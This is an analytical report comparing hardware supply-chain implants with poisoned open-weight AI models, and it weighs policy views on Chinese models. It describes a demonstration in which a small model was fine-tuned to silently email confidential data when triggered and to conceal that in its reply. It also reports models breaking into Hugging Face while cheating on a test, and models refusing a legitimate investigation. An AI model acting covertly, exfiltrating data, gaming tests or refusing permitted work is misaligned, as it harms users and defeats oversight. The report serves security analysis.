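# Hardware Interdiction and Implants Compared with Poisoned Model Weights

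## What a hardware implant is and what an open-weight model file is

A hardware implant is a component or piece of firmware secretly added to a device to give an outsider access to or control of it. Firmware is software stored in a device's chips that runs before and beneath the operating system. Intelligence services have put implants into network equipment on its way to the buyer. According to the security writer Bruce Schneier in *Supply-Chain Security and Trust* (2019), the US National Security Agency (NSA) subverted Cisco routers in transit to the Syrian telephone company.

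An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it computes with, for anyone to download and run. Some officials now fear that a rival state could train a hidden harmful behaviour into such a model and release it, so that its victims would install the sabotage themselves. A weight file is very different from a server with a hardware implant, although the two are easily compared. Each server is a separate physical object that many people handle between design and installation, while a weight file is data that anyone can copy exactly.

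### From chip design to the machine room

A router or server starts as a set of chip designs. Engineers describe each circuit in a specialised programming language. Design software turns the description into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and their connections, and then into a physical layout. A fabrication plant uses the layout to print the circuit onto silicon. Other factories package the chips and solder them, along with many smaller parts, onto a printed circuit board. The manufacturer tests the result, loads firmware and cryptographic keys, and ships the machine to the customer, often through a distributor.

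*Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (Areno, 2020), a white paper for Intel, divides this path into seven stages and lists the known attacks at each. During design, an attacker could corrupt the design tools so that they insert circuitry that works normally until it receives one particular input. Ready-made blocks bought from other firms may also contain hidden functions. At fabrication and assembly, someone can add circuitry or swap a component for a look-alike. An attacker who cannot get into the plant can instead mix bad parts into an approved supplier's deliveries. Testing should catch some of this, unless the tester falsifies the results. Attacks during the loading of keys and settings are harder to notice, since a weak key or a wrongly set fuse leaves the device open without any foreign part on the board. Finally, someone who opens the box in transit can alter a product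 that has already passed its most thorough tests.

An insider can do damage at any of these stages, and Schneier estimates that thousands of people could each slip a back door into a finished product alone. The journalist Brian Krebs (2018) pointed out that a brand name often does not reveal who made the parts inside. He added that a typical server board can hold hundreds of chips, and one bad chip is enough. He was writing the day after Bloomberg alleged that Chinese spies had hidden chips on Supermicro server boards, an allegation the companies denied. *The Big Hack Explained* (Mehta, Lu and colleagues, 2020) traces the exposure of circuit boards to two decades of outsourced production.

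In *Supply Chain Security Talk* (2019), the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang calls the whole supply chain a "time of check, time of use" problem, because an attacker can tamper with a product after it is inspected and before it is used. He compares checking the design files, locking down the assembly line and then sending the product by courier to compiling a program with great care and then sending it unprotected over the internet.

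### Firmware changes, added components and altered chips

The tampering itself takes three main forms, which differ a good deal in cost and in what they leave behind.

An attacker can change a device's firmware without altering the hardware by rewriting the contents of a memory chip. The device runs the new code the next time it starts. Areno notes that many devices do not check the integrity of their firmware before running it, so anyone who handles such a device in transit could alter the firmware. The change leaves a trace, because the stored bytes no longer match the manufacturer's. As a standard defence, the manufacturer signs its firmware cryptographically, and the processor refuses to run code without a valid signature.

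An added component is an extra part on the board, a part hidden in a connector, or a part that replaces a harmless one. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *SoK*, a review of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, describe how the researcher Monta Elkins attached a very small, general-purpose microcontroller to a commercial router's serial port, which technicians use for maintenance. The chip could trigger a password reset and change the firewall settings, giving an attacker remote access. The attack needed no special engineering because the port accepted an administrator's commands, without a password, from anything wired to it. Harrison and colleagues conclude that sound design would have stopped most of the board attacks they reviewed, including most of those that spies are known to have used.

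An altered chip carries its malicious change, a hardware trojan, in the circuit itself. This is much harder than altering a board because, according to Harrison and colleagues, the features an attacker must work on are a hundred to a million times smaller, and a chip may hold more than a billion transistors where a board has tens to thousands of components. Many security architects therefore leave chip tampering out of the threats they plan for, though Harrison and colleagues accept that it is a realistic threat to critical systems facing a hostile state. Testing offers limited assurance because, as Areno observes, in most cases nobody can try every possible input. For example, if a circuit reacts to a single 64-bit value, there are about 18 billion billion candidates, and a tester who tried a billion a second would need more than 500 years to get through them.

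Some methods fall between adding a component and altering a chip. An attacker can hide a second piece of silicon inside a legitimate chip's package and connect the two with fine wires. Margin Research's *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022) repeats Huang's estimate that such an implant costs in the low tens of thousands of dollars, and that a version for the smallest kind of package costs several hundred thousand. These figures come from conference slides and are reliable only to an order of magnitude, but at those prices organisations far smaller than a national intelligence service could afford the work.

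### Code beneath the operating system

An attacker gains a great deal by getting below the operating system. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft for the US standards institute NIST, describes a computer as a stack of layers. Applications and the operating system sit at the top and depend on the hardware and firmware underneath, where there may be tens or even hundreds of small controllers, each running its own code. Much of that code is highly privileged, meaning it can reach parts of the machine that ordinary programs cannot.

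Antivirus software runs on top of the operating system and reads the disk and memory through it, so code in a lower layer, such as firmware, can interfere with what the scanner receives. Reinstalling the operating system does not remove a firmware implant, because the firmware is stored in separate chips that the installer does not touch. NIST notes that owners may rarely or never update a device's firmware. An implant there can therefore outlast several generations of the software above it.

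A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's main board, separate from the main processor and its operating system. It monitors temperatures, voltages and fan speeds, and it lets an administrator reconfigure or update the server remotely. It keeps working when the server is shut down, as long as the board has power. These features help the people who run data centres, but they also make the controller useful to an intruder. In their advice on protecting BMCs, the NSA (2023) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that an attacker could use one to switch off the checks on start-up software, alter data on attached disks and spread implants across a network.

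Attackers can get in without any tampering. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and nine working exploits. The vulnerabilities were accidental. Margin Research tells people assessing suppliers that poor security practice removes the need for a back door.

### What a model file holds

A language model is a neural network, a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations with billions of adjustable numbers. To train it, the developer feeds it text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts every number slightly to improve the network's prediction of the next word. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions. The weights are the final values of these numbers.

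A developer can keep a model's weights private and sell access through an app, or publish them. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a 2025 Stanford brief on Chinese models by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, defines open-weight models as those whose weights anyone may download, use and modify outside the developer's own service. Developers seldom publish the training data and code as well, so users get the trained model without a record of its training. Publication usually means uploading a folder to a hosting site such as Hugging Face. The weights take up most of the folder. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes. The folder also contains a small configuration file with the network's dimensions, a vocabulary file that maps fragments of text to numbers, and a licence.

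This folder does nothing on its own. To use the model, someone must run a separate program that builds the neural network from the configuration file, loads the weights into a graphics processor's memory, converts the user's text into numbers and carries out the multiplications. The output is a score for every possible next fragment of text. The program picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Any access to the computer network, the disk or the screen goes through the program, and the weights supply only the numbers for the arithmetic.

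In Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?*, Jason Martin of the security company HiddenLayer argued that a model running on a company's own machines will not send data back to China by itself, which follows from how the software works. His broader remark, that nothing intrinsic in the weights "says it's going to compromise you", is too strong. The weights determine the output, and if someone has trained them to produce harmful output in certain circumstances, they will do so on any machine.

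A model can also come with malicious code, which is a separate danger from a harmful behaviour in the weights. Many older model files use pickle, the Python language's usual format for saving objects. A pickle file consists of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer, so opening a hostile file may run an attacker's program. The newer safetensors format contains only a short header with the name, number type and shape of each table of weights, followed by the numbers, so loading it executes no code from the file. Some publishers also ship scripts with their models, which deserve the same suspicion as any other stranger's code. Converting a poisoned model from pickle to safetensors removes any smuggled program but keeps the learned behaviour, because that behaviour is stored in the values of the numbers. The term "poisoned weights"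 covers only weights that someone has trained or edited so that the model hides a harmful behaviour.

Unlike a server, a weight file is easy to check against another copy by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing a single bit of the file gives an entirely different result. Two users in different countries who compute the same hash can assume they have the same model. Huang points out that hardware has no equivalent, because checking a device this way would mean taking it apart and inspecting every transistor and wire, which would probably destroy it. A matching hash shows only that the copies are identical. If the developer poisoned the weights before publishing them, every exact copy will be poisoned and still have the correct hash.

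Many people do not run the original file. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe supply chains in which successive parties modify a model and pass it on, often across borders, and any of them could add a hidden behaviour. Each modified version is a new file with a new hash, so the original developer's hash cannot be used to verify it. No one can recall a bad release of published weights, because copies stay wherever people have saved them. A company that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with a faulty update of GPT-4o in April 2025.

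### Trigger, targeting and persistence

For both implants and poisoned weights, a trigger is the input or condition that sets off a hidden behaviour. For example, a model that checks a company's invoices might handle them all correctly except those that contain a certain supplier number, the trigger, which it always approves.

Targeting is the operator's ability to affect chosen victims and no one else. The anonymous guide *hardware implants*, from Securing Hardware, explains that if a spy adds a chip at the factory to keep costs down, the chip ends up on every board the factory makes, even if only one customer is of interest. The spy can still be selective later. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques, notes that some attackers distribute malicious software widely and then continue the attack only against particular victims, in a passage that Y-Security reproduces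 in *T1195 Supply Chain Compromise*.

An implant or planted behaviour persists if it survives updates, reinstallation or retraining. For example, malicious firmware in a laptop's memory chip has persisted if it still runs after someone wipes the disk and installs a fresh operating system. For a model, the usual test is whether the planted behaviour survives fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data.

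How much harm a poisoned model could do depends heavily on what its user has connected it to. A model that only returns text can mislead its reader, or put a flaw into code that someone then has to copy and run. An agent is a model inside a program that treats some of its output as commands, such as opening a file, running a script or sending a message. A poisoned model in an agent can use whatever permissions the user has given the agent, including any internet access, and nobody has to read the output first.

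## Three views of how the two compare

In Washington, the argument about Chinese models usually starts from Huawei, the Chinese company that sells more telecom equipment than any other. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China open their joint report of 20 November 2026 with Huawei's history. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese maker, threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress eventually had to pay for its removal. According to Chinmayi Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), Congress first set aside $1.9 billion, approved costs then rose to $4.98 billion, and six years later the work remains unfinished.

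Sharma, who teaches law at Fordham University, notes that the comparison already shapes policy. Seven senators cited the removal programme when they urged the Commerce Department to examine Chinese models closely. In its annual defence bill of December 2025, Congress ordered DeepSeek's models off Pentagon systems within 30 days.

Poisoned weights resemble the fears about Huawei more than they resemble interdiction. When the NSA altered Cisco's routers in transit, it tampered with another company's product, and a suspicious customer could in principle have asked Cisco for a clean device to compare. The fear about Huawei was that the manufacturer itself would build in access for its government, either to spy or to shut down networks in wartime. Likewise, if a developer poisoned its own weights, its users would have no clean original to check their copy against.

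Some people conclude from this history that a published model would make a poor weapon. Others conclude that it would make a better weapon than a tampered router, and a third group thinks the first two are focusing on the wrong thing.

### A public model is a poor substitute for an implant

On this view, an intelligence service that published a sabotaged model would lose most of the advantages of an implant. Sharma writes that a downloaded weight file is "genuinely unlike a Huawei switch", because its owner can copy it, run it on their own machines and keep it forever. The full argument has four premises.

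1. Everyone receives the same file, so the maker cannot give one customer a doctored copy and everyone else a clean one.
2. Anyone can study the file for as long as they like, and a single discovery would expose the operation to every user at once.
3. The model runs on the user's machines and has no line back to its maker, who cannot see where it is running, send it new orders or switch it off.
4. The hidden risks that remain are common to all AI systems, and a careful company's ordinary precautions can deal with them.

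The first two premises follow from the way developers publish weights. Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, illustrates the third in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) with the aftermath of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. Hugging Face wanted an AI model to go through the attack log, which contained more than 17,000 events. The leading commercial models refused because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, on its own hardware. The company finished in hours a job that usually takes days, and it could guarantee that none of its sensitive data went elsewhere.

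Uren takes this as a reason not to ban foreign open-weight models outright. It also distinguishes models from network equipment. A router passes traffic to and from the outside world, so a tampered router always has a way to reach its operator. But a model's owner can run it on a computer with no outside connection, and it will work just as well for a task like reading a log.

The best source for the fourth premise is Uren's review of the House report. Uren (2026) found the report "a bit handwavy" about the specific risks to companies that use Chinese models. As he reads it, the committees warn that the risks are growing and that ordinary security evaluations might not detect problems. He replies that the same is probably true of any AI system, wherever it comes from, and that organisations should plan for it. He is reassured by the food delivery company DoorDash, which told the committees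 that it treats these models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks model files against cryptographic hashes, accepts only secure file formats and uses several overlapping guardrails.

DoorDash's list is sensible, but its hashes and secure formats don't protect against behaviour the developer trained into the model before publishing it. A company protects itself from that by distrusting what the model says and proposes to do, which is harder to keep up as it gives the model more work.

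Neither Sharma nor Uren holds this view as a complete position. Both go on to say that the larger danger is commercial dependence.

### Poisoned weights are as dangerous, or worse

The House committees use the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. A technician can replace a radio on a cell tower, but the committees' chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, write that a model "can be downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the technical side of the argument most clearly. David Kaplan works for Origin, a company that sells software for monitoring what AI agents do, so he has a commercial interest in the threat. Together, the committees and Kaplan rely on five premises.

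5. A model spreads into products whose users do not know they have it, so it is harder to trace than a piece of equipment.
6. Copies and adaptations inherit whatever the maker trained into the original.
7. Ordinary tests may miss a planted behaviour, because it can lie dormant until its trigger appears and nobody can read a purpose off the weights.
8. A model that controls an agent's tools can do harm wherever it runs, so running it on one's own computers is no protection.
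9. The Chinese government can make its developers cooperate.

Chinese weights can spread inside American products. Anysphere, which makes the popular AI coding program Cursor, built a proprietary coding model on top of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Uren cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of the American traffic it handled went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that such figures could greatly understate use, because nobody counts the models that companies run privately.

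The chairmen's contrast with a radio, however, mixes the difficulty of tracing a model with that of replacing it. They are probably right that tracing a renamed model through other companies' products is harder than finding a radio. But they say that replacing a model once it is found can take months, while removing Huawei's equipment has taken six years so far. The "AI bill of materials" they recommend, a list of the models inside a product, would help with the tracing.

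Kaplan is most useful on the eighth premise. Many Western companies assume they are safe because they run Chinese models on their own computers or through an American hosting service. He argues that they treat the network as the threat and overlook the agent, which can already send email and write files. To show this, he further trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small Chinese model with half a billion weights, on about 200 invented examples. Half were ordinary conversations about pharmaceuticals. The other half paired signs of secret research, such as a compound code, a laboratory value or the word "confidential", with an instruction the model was to carry out silently. When a researcher in his simulation asked for help with a document about an unpublished drug, the model emailed the data to an outside address learned in training, then gave a helpful answer that did not mention the email.

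Kaplan calls this the smallest believable version of the attack, and his email tool did not send anything. The demonstration still shows that premise 3 needs a qualification. A weight file cannot contact its maker on its own, but a user can make contact possible by connecting the model to email. The demonstration does not show that such behaviour would go unnoticed in a large model used by thousands of companies, some of which log every message their agents send.

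Kaplan also cites a historical precedent for hiding sabotage in something public. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had designed. Encryption depends on random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. The standard contained two fixed constants, and anyone who knew a secret number linking them could predict the rest of the generator's output after seeing about 32 bytes. Two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that such a back door was possible. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that it was real, and Reuters reported that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. NIST withdrew it in 2014. Kaplan does not call the story confirmed.

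Both sides can cite the precedent. Outsiders found the weakness within about a year because the standard was open to study, as premise 2 would predict, yet products kept using the generator for years. In 2012 someone replaced the constant in Juniper's firewalls with their own and took control of the weakness. The author of a planted trigger in a public model also risks losing exclusive control of it, since anyone who learns the trigger can use it.

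The ninth premise has the least direct support. Kaplan looked for public evidence that any state gives its AI companies a ready-made backdoor and found none. He did find that Chinese rules of 2023 require generative AI to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", and that regulators test models before release. He also cites a study in which DeepSeek's R1 model kept its censorship when run offline on the user's own hardware, so a model's weights can contain restrictions that a government wants. This censorship follows from a published policy, though, and anyone can observe it by asking about a forbidden subject. Covert sabotage would need a secret order, people willing to carry it out and a trigger that nobody else comes across.

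The committees also cite *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory that the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September. It concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. They think the Chinese government was likely aware of it. In the executive summary, they allege that the companies took capabilities, but not that any Chinese model contains a backdoor, a trigger or other hidden behaviour.

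News accounts of the advisory support the same reading. The warning signs listed in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) are of bulk copying, such as accounts that run day and night. The hidden material mentioned in ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) is the private reasoning of American models, which the Chinese companies tried to extract. According to Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction*, the agencies' national security concern is that better Chinese models could strengthen China's military and its cyberattacks.

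The agencies come closest to tampering when they advise American companies to subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers, so that the copied material is less useful as training data. Help Net Security lists shallower reasoning and deliberately inconsistent style among the methods. These changes would mildly interfere with a rival's training but would not plant a trigger. The advisory's only support for the ninth premise is the agencies' belief that Beijing probably knew what its companies were doing, which falls far short of evidence that it directs them to sabotage their own models.

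Some of the committees' other examples also concern a different danger, which is outsiders using a capable model against someone else. They say that a model from Zhipu, another name for Z.ai, can build complete cyberattacks by itself, and that anyone can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. They also describe break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The victims had not installed anything Chinese, and the models would have been just as useful to the attacker with weights that had not been poisoned.

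The committees address hidden behaviour more directly in the last of their five findings, writing that the "behavior and security properties" of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* paraphrases this as a warning that the models could acquire functions that conventional tests miss. The finding supports premise 7 as a claim about the limits of testing, but it contains no accusation that any company planted hidden behaviour.

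### What counts is dependence on the supplier

Sharma agrees that a weight file gives its owner real control, but argues that neither the people who want to ban such files nor the people who celebrate them take their reasoning far enough. In her account, China gained power from Huawei because other countries could not do without Huawei's equipment. Her argument has four premises.

10. Huawei gave China leverage although there is no publicly confirmed case of a state using a Huawei backdoor for espionage.
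11. Users of a model need its maker's next release, and the maker or its government can withhold it.
12. Chips, cloud services, licences and trained engineers collect around a family of models and make it expensive to leave.
13. This leverage works in the open, so finding a backdoor, or ruling one out, would change little.

Her main example is Ethiopia. In 2006 ZTE offered the country $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national telephone network, without the demands for economic reform that Western lenders made. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded the contracts without competition and would be repaying the money for more than a decade. It eventually split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some bargaining power. China's other gains were also public. Sharma lists a lead in the patents that companies declare essential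 to 5G and enough standing at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms body, to propose a new architecture for the internet.

The tenth premise is rightly worded with care. The public learned that the NSA had intercepted Cisco's routers only because someone leaked the agency's documents, so the lack of a confirmed Huawei case is weak evidence that none exists. Sharma's argument could still hold if one were found, because it requires only that China's influence did not depend on a backdoor. The Ethiopian case supports that claim well.

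She sees the same pattern forming around models. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and earns money when users move to its cloud service. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format that it said was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on the day it came out in spring 2026. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" project that turned out to be DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, but withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

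China may already be preparing to use the eleventh premise. Jason Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says Chinese authorities have reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including some not yet released. Such a restriction would do less harm than switching off a telephone network, because the models users had already downloaded would keep working as before while competitors moved ahead.

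Sharma concedes that the dependence is shallow for now. Moving a Chinese model onto American chips takes days, and the leading regional models in Southeast Asia deliberately mix American and Chinese bases. A ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter is, in her words, still "a shopper". The twelfth premise is therefore a forecast, which will come true only if adapted models, software tools and trained staff accumulate around Chinese models faster than users can move them.

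The House committees share much of this view. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) appeared under a headline accusing China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Four of the report's five findings cover how widely companies use the models, why they choose them, distillation, and a deliberate Chinese strategy of dependence. The committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe the strategy as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies calls using state policy and capital to kill off competitors a traditional Chinese method. Uren agrees that the greater risk is that American companies cannot compete. By the committees' figures, American models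 can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

A planned sabotage campaign would fit poorly with this strategy. A supplier that wants repeat business from foreign customers has a lot to lose if one of them finds a trigger, and every other Chinese model would probably lose customers too. Sharma does not make this argument, but it strengthens her case that the backdoor is secondary. The argument holds only while the supplier values its customers. In a war, or shortly before one, a government might decide that sabotage was worth the lost trade, and years of successful exports would have given it more targets.

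### Selection, duration and control, and inspection

The first dispute is about selection. A spy who intercepts a parcel can read the customer's name on the label. A developer who publishes a model must build the selection into the weights in advance, as a trigger that the intended victims will supply and other people rarely will. Kaplan's trigger, confidential drug research, can pick out an industry but not one company in it. The poor-substitute view depends on premise 1 holding even when the maker uses triggers. Its opponents' case depends on a trigger that is narrow enough to escape notice but common enough in the victim's work to go off. The consulting firm Booz Allen, among others, has looked for such selective behaviour in released Chinese models. A saboteur who wanted damage everywhere would not need to select victims, but would have a much harder time staying hidden.

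An attacker may have either duration or control without the other. Sharma's point that users can keep a file for ever applies equally to anything hidden in it, so a planted behaviour could outlast the maker's interest in the victim. To last, the behaviour must also survive any retraining by the user, and the chairmen assume in premise 6 that it does. Control means being able to see where the model is running, change its instructions or stop it. Kaplan's model could send data out, but nothing in his demonstration let its author do any of those things afterwards. A supplier on whom users depend has another route, since it could plant something in each new release they install.

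Premises 2 and 7 have opposite implications for inspection. An examiner who clears a weight file has cleared every exact copy of it, but one who clears a server learns little about the next one off the production line. The advantage of weight files matters only if examiners know how to find a planted behaviour in billions of numbers, and much of the policy argument depends on whether they do. Sharma favours inspecting both open and closed models, with restrictions on government purchases of models. The House committees recommend evaluating Chinese models systematically, and also barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure whatever the evaluations find.

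## Choosing the victim: intercepted shipments and triggers in a public model

Selection is best documented for hardware, because one of the people involved described it to colleagues in writing. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010) is a two-page article from the NSA's internal newsletter. SIGINT means signals intelligence, the collection of other people's communications. The published copies omit the name of the author, who ran the agency's Access and Target Development unit. Edward Snowden leaked the article, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald first published it in a book in May 2014.

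### From the parcel to the phone network

The NSA intercepted a shipment of servers or routers on its way to a target and diverted it to a secret location. There, staff of Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the agency's hacking unit, installed a beacon, an implant that signals to its operator that it is in place and reachable. They then repacked the equipment and sent it on to the buyer. The article's two photographs show staff carefully opening a parcel and the "load station" where they add the beacon.

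In the author's example, a beacon contacted the NSA's covert servers several months after installation. Operators used the connection to break further into the device and survey the network around it. The agency had chosen the buyer before intercepting the parcel, but it decided what to collect only after seeing where the device had been installed.

The version of the NSA article that Greenwald published ended at the survey. In January 2015 the German magazine Der Spiegel published a fuller copy, which names the buyer as the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, the state phone company. The analysts knew that the company wanted the devices for its internet backbone, the high-capacity lines that carry traffic across the country, but not that its mobile network ran over the same backbone. The NSA, which had never broken into that network before, could now automatically copy records of who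 had called whom and where they were. It then gained access to the records of other mobile networks in the region, and to a telephone switch that gave it the content of targets' calls.

Neither version names the maker of the Syrian equipment. CIO's *To avoid NSA, Cisco gear gets delivered to strange addresses* (2015) notes that a box in one photograph has Cisco's name on the side. Bruce Schneier seems to combine the photograph with the Syrian story when he says the NSA subverted Cisco routers on their way to Syria. He may be right, but the article does not establish it.

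The author was also advertising the unit's work to colleagues and ended the Syrian story with "A very successful operation!" The article gives no count of the parcels TAO opened, the beacons that never made contact or the deliveries that aroused suspicion. It is good evidence that the method worked at least once, but much weaker evidence for the author's claim that such operations were among TAO's most productive.

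One company received the altered equipment, but anyone who used a Syrian mobile phone could appear in the records the NSA copied. That breadth may be an advantage for an intelligence service, but it would be a serious problem for a saboteur who wanted to disable one office and leave its neighbours alone.

Choosing a buyer also requires knowing what it orders, from whom and when. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, a survey of leaked intelligence documents, describes a 2013 NSA slide about a network that carried classified phone calls over the internet. After analysts studied the target's buying habits in detail, the NSA intercepted an order from a Chinese manufacturer at an overseas location and added beacons. *Core Secrets*, an article on other leaked documents, gives the agency's definition of supply-chain operations, which covers changes to equipment "in a target's supply chain".

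An intelligence service can avoid interception by becoming the supplier. According to a leaked American document published by The Intercept, France's foreign intelligence agency delivered computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002, and by 2004 could read everything that passed through them. The Americans' source had only indirect access, so this account is less well supported than the Syrian case. If it is true, the French did not have to search for the right parcel, because every machine in the delivery was going to the victim.

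### Cisco tries to hide the address

Cisco's general counsel, Mark Chandler, responded on the day Greenwald's book appeared, 13 May 2014, writing that governments should not interfere with companies' lawful deliveries of internet equipment. Two days later the chief executive, John Chambers, complained in a letter to President Obama. Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA* reproduces the passage in which he wrote, "We simply cannot operate this way." He also asked for "new standards of conduct" for the NSA. He went further at a press session the following week, calling for "rules of the road among countries" under which all of them would leave the supply chain alone, as Network Computing's *NSA Reports Prompt Chambers To Ask Obama For Changes* (2014) reports.

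Cisco also had to tell its customers whether their routers were safe, and it published its assessment, *Customer Recommendations*, on 16 May. The company concluded that the leaked article contained nothing about specific Cisco products or about how the NSA intercepted parcels and built its implants. It also found no new security vulnerabilities. Customers therefore had nothing specific to look for, and Cisco advised them to secure their devices and monitor their networks for unexpected traffic. Monitoring made sense because a beacon must eventually send a signal over the victim's network, where a careful administrator might see it.

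In March 2015 John Stewart, Cisco's security chief, described a more direct countermeasure at a conference in Melbourne. For its most worried customers, Cisco would ship equipment to an address unconnected to them. If an agency could not tell which parcel was going to its target, "you'd have to target all of them," he said, according to The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015). Some customers collected their equipment from the distributor themselves.

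The decoys were meant to stop an interceptor from identifying the right parcel, the step that makes interception selective. An interceptor who can't do this must give up or open many more parcels, which costs more and gives more people a chance to notice. But the scheme depends on the agency finding its target by reading the address label. Analysts who know an organisation's buying habits, or who read its email, could learn the decoy address. Stewart said that a dedicated team with enough time would probably still succeed at least once, although CIO reports that he thought the risk low for most customers.

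Cisco had also looked inside some of its routers for foreign parts and found none. When asked at the same event whether Cisco had ever identified strange hardware in its products, Stewart replied that only the NSA would know for sure what to look for.

### Routers with the same implant for every buyer

A poisoned public model is more like a product with the same hidden access in every unit than like an intercepted parcel. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, told The Intercept that tampering during design or manufacture is "highly risky for the attacker" and that safer methods usually exist. In August 2026 the security company VulnCheck described a Chinese manufacturer that seemed unconcerned about that risk.

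Shenzhen Zhibotong Electronics (ZBT) makes inexpensive routers that use mobile phone networks. It sells them as Zbtlink, and other companies sell them under their own names. In *ENDLESSDOORS Is Phoning Home. Pick Up*, Baines describes how VulnCheck began by buying one router on Alibaba and listing the programs running on it. Two of them had the name of a routine Linux task but lacked the brackets that Linux puts around the real ones. They belonged to an implant that regularly contacted a remote server and carried out any commands it sent back, with full control of the router. The implant did not check who was running the server, so VulnCheck took over the device by setting up a server of its own.

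Jacob Baines, VulnCheck's chief technology officer, then checked the manufacturer's download page. Every firmware image there, roughly two dozen covering 20 models, contained the same implant. Because the company published its firmware, he could quickly extend the finding from one router to the rest. Cisco could not find the NSA's implants this way, because the agency put them into individual devices and not into any file that Cisco published.

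VulnCheck bought an $88 router from a small New York company through Amazon, and it turned out to be a relabelled ZBT model. Baines reports in *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain* that the router's older firmware contained two further implants, DARKLANTERN and SPEAKINGSTONE. DARKLANTERN listens for instructions from the internet and carries out any that are in the right format, whoever sends them. SPEAKINGSTONE contacts a server itself, and can steal the owner's internet login or redirect the owner's traffic.

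VulnCheck used a different method for each implant to find other devices that carried it. DARKLANTERN answers a short message from anyone, so the researchers sent that message across the internet. Between 18 and 21 August they got replies from 203 devices in 22 countries. For SPEAKINGSTONE, they found the domain name of a backup server hidden in the firmware. Nobody owned the domain, so they registered it and recorded the devices that made contact. By 21 August, 392 devices had done so, 390 of them in China. Most were a single model on the network of China Mobile, a state-owned phone company.

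Both counts fall far short of the full number. The scan could find only routers that were directly reachable from the internet, and the backup domain received connections only from devices that nobody had set up to use a main server. WaterISAC's *Backdoor Identified in Chinese-Made Zbtlink Router Firmware* (2026), an alert for water utilities, cites researchers' estimate that the first implant affected at least 100,000 routers. Baines writes that VulnCheck cannot list every rebranded model.

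Exposure depended on what people had bought, and many could not have known they had bought ZBT's hardware, which appears under other brands in products for caravans. Operators also use one of its older models on oil pipelines, trains and roadside billboards. The Canadian company MOFI sells a router built on ZBT hardware but writes its own firmware, and Baines found no implant in the version he examined.

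ZBT says the first implant is a tool for after-sales support. According to TechRadar's *Another top router maker accused of firmware having backdoors*, the company also said it generally kept the feature only on sample units. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that every image on the download page, which ZBT later withdrew, contained it. Baines found no way for a customer to request or approve the support. His wider conclusion, that the devices in China are "domestic Chinese surveillance technology", is less certain. Phone companies routinely manage their customers' routers remotely, and a badly secured management system could produce much the same pattern. Tom's Hardware's *Security researchers find surveillance implants in Chinese-made routers sold worldwide* accepts the surveillance reading but notes that VulnCheck didn't show every ZBT router to be a spying device. Baines published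 strong evidence of what an operator could do with these implants, but no evidence that an operator had used them against a particular person.
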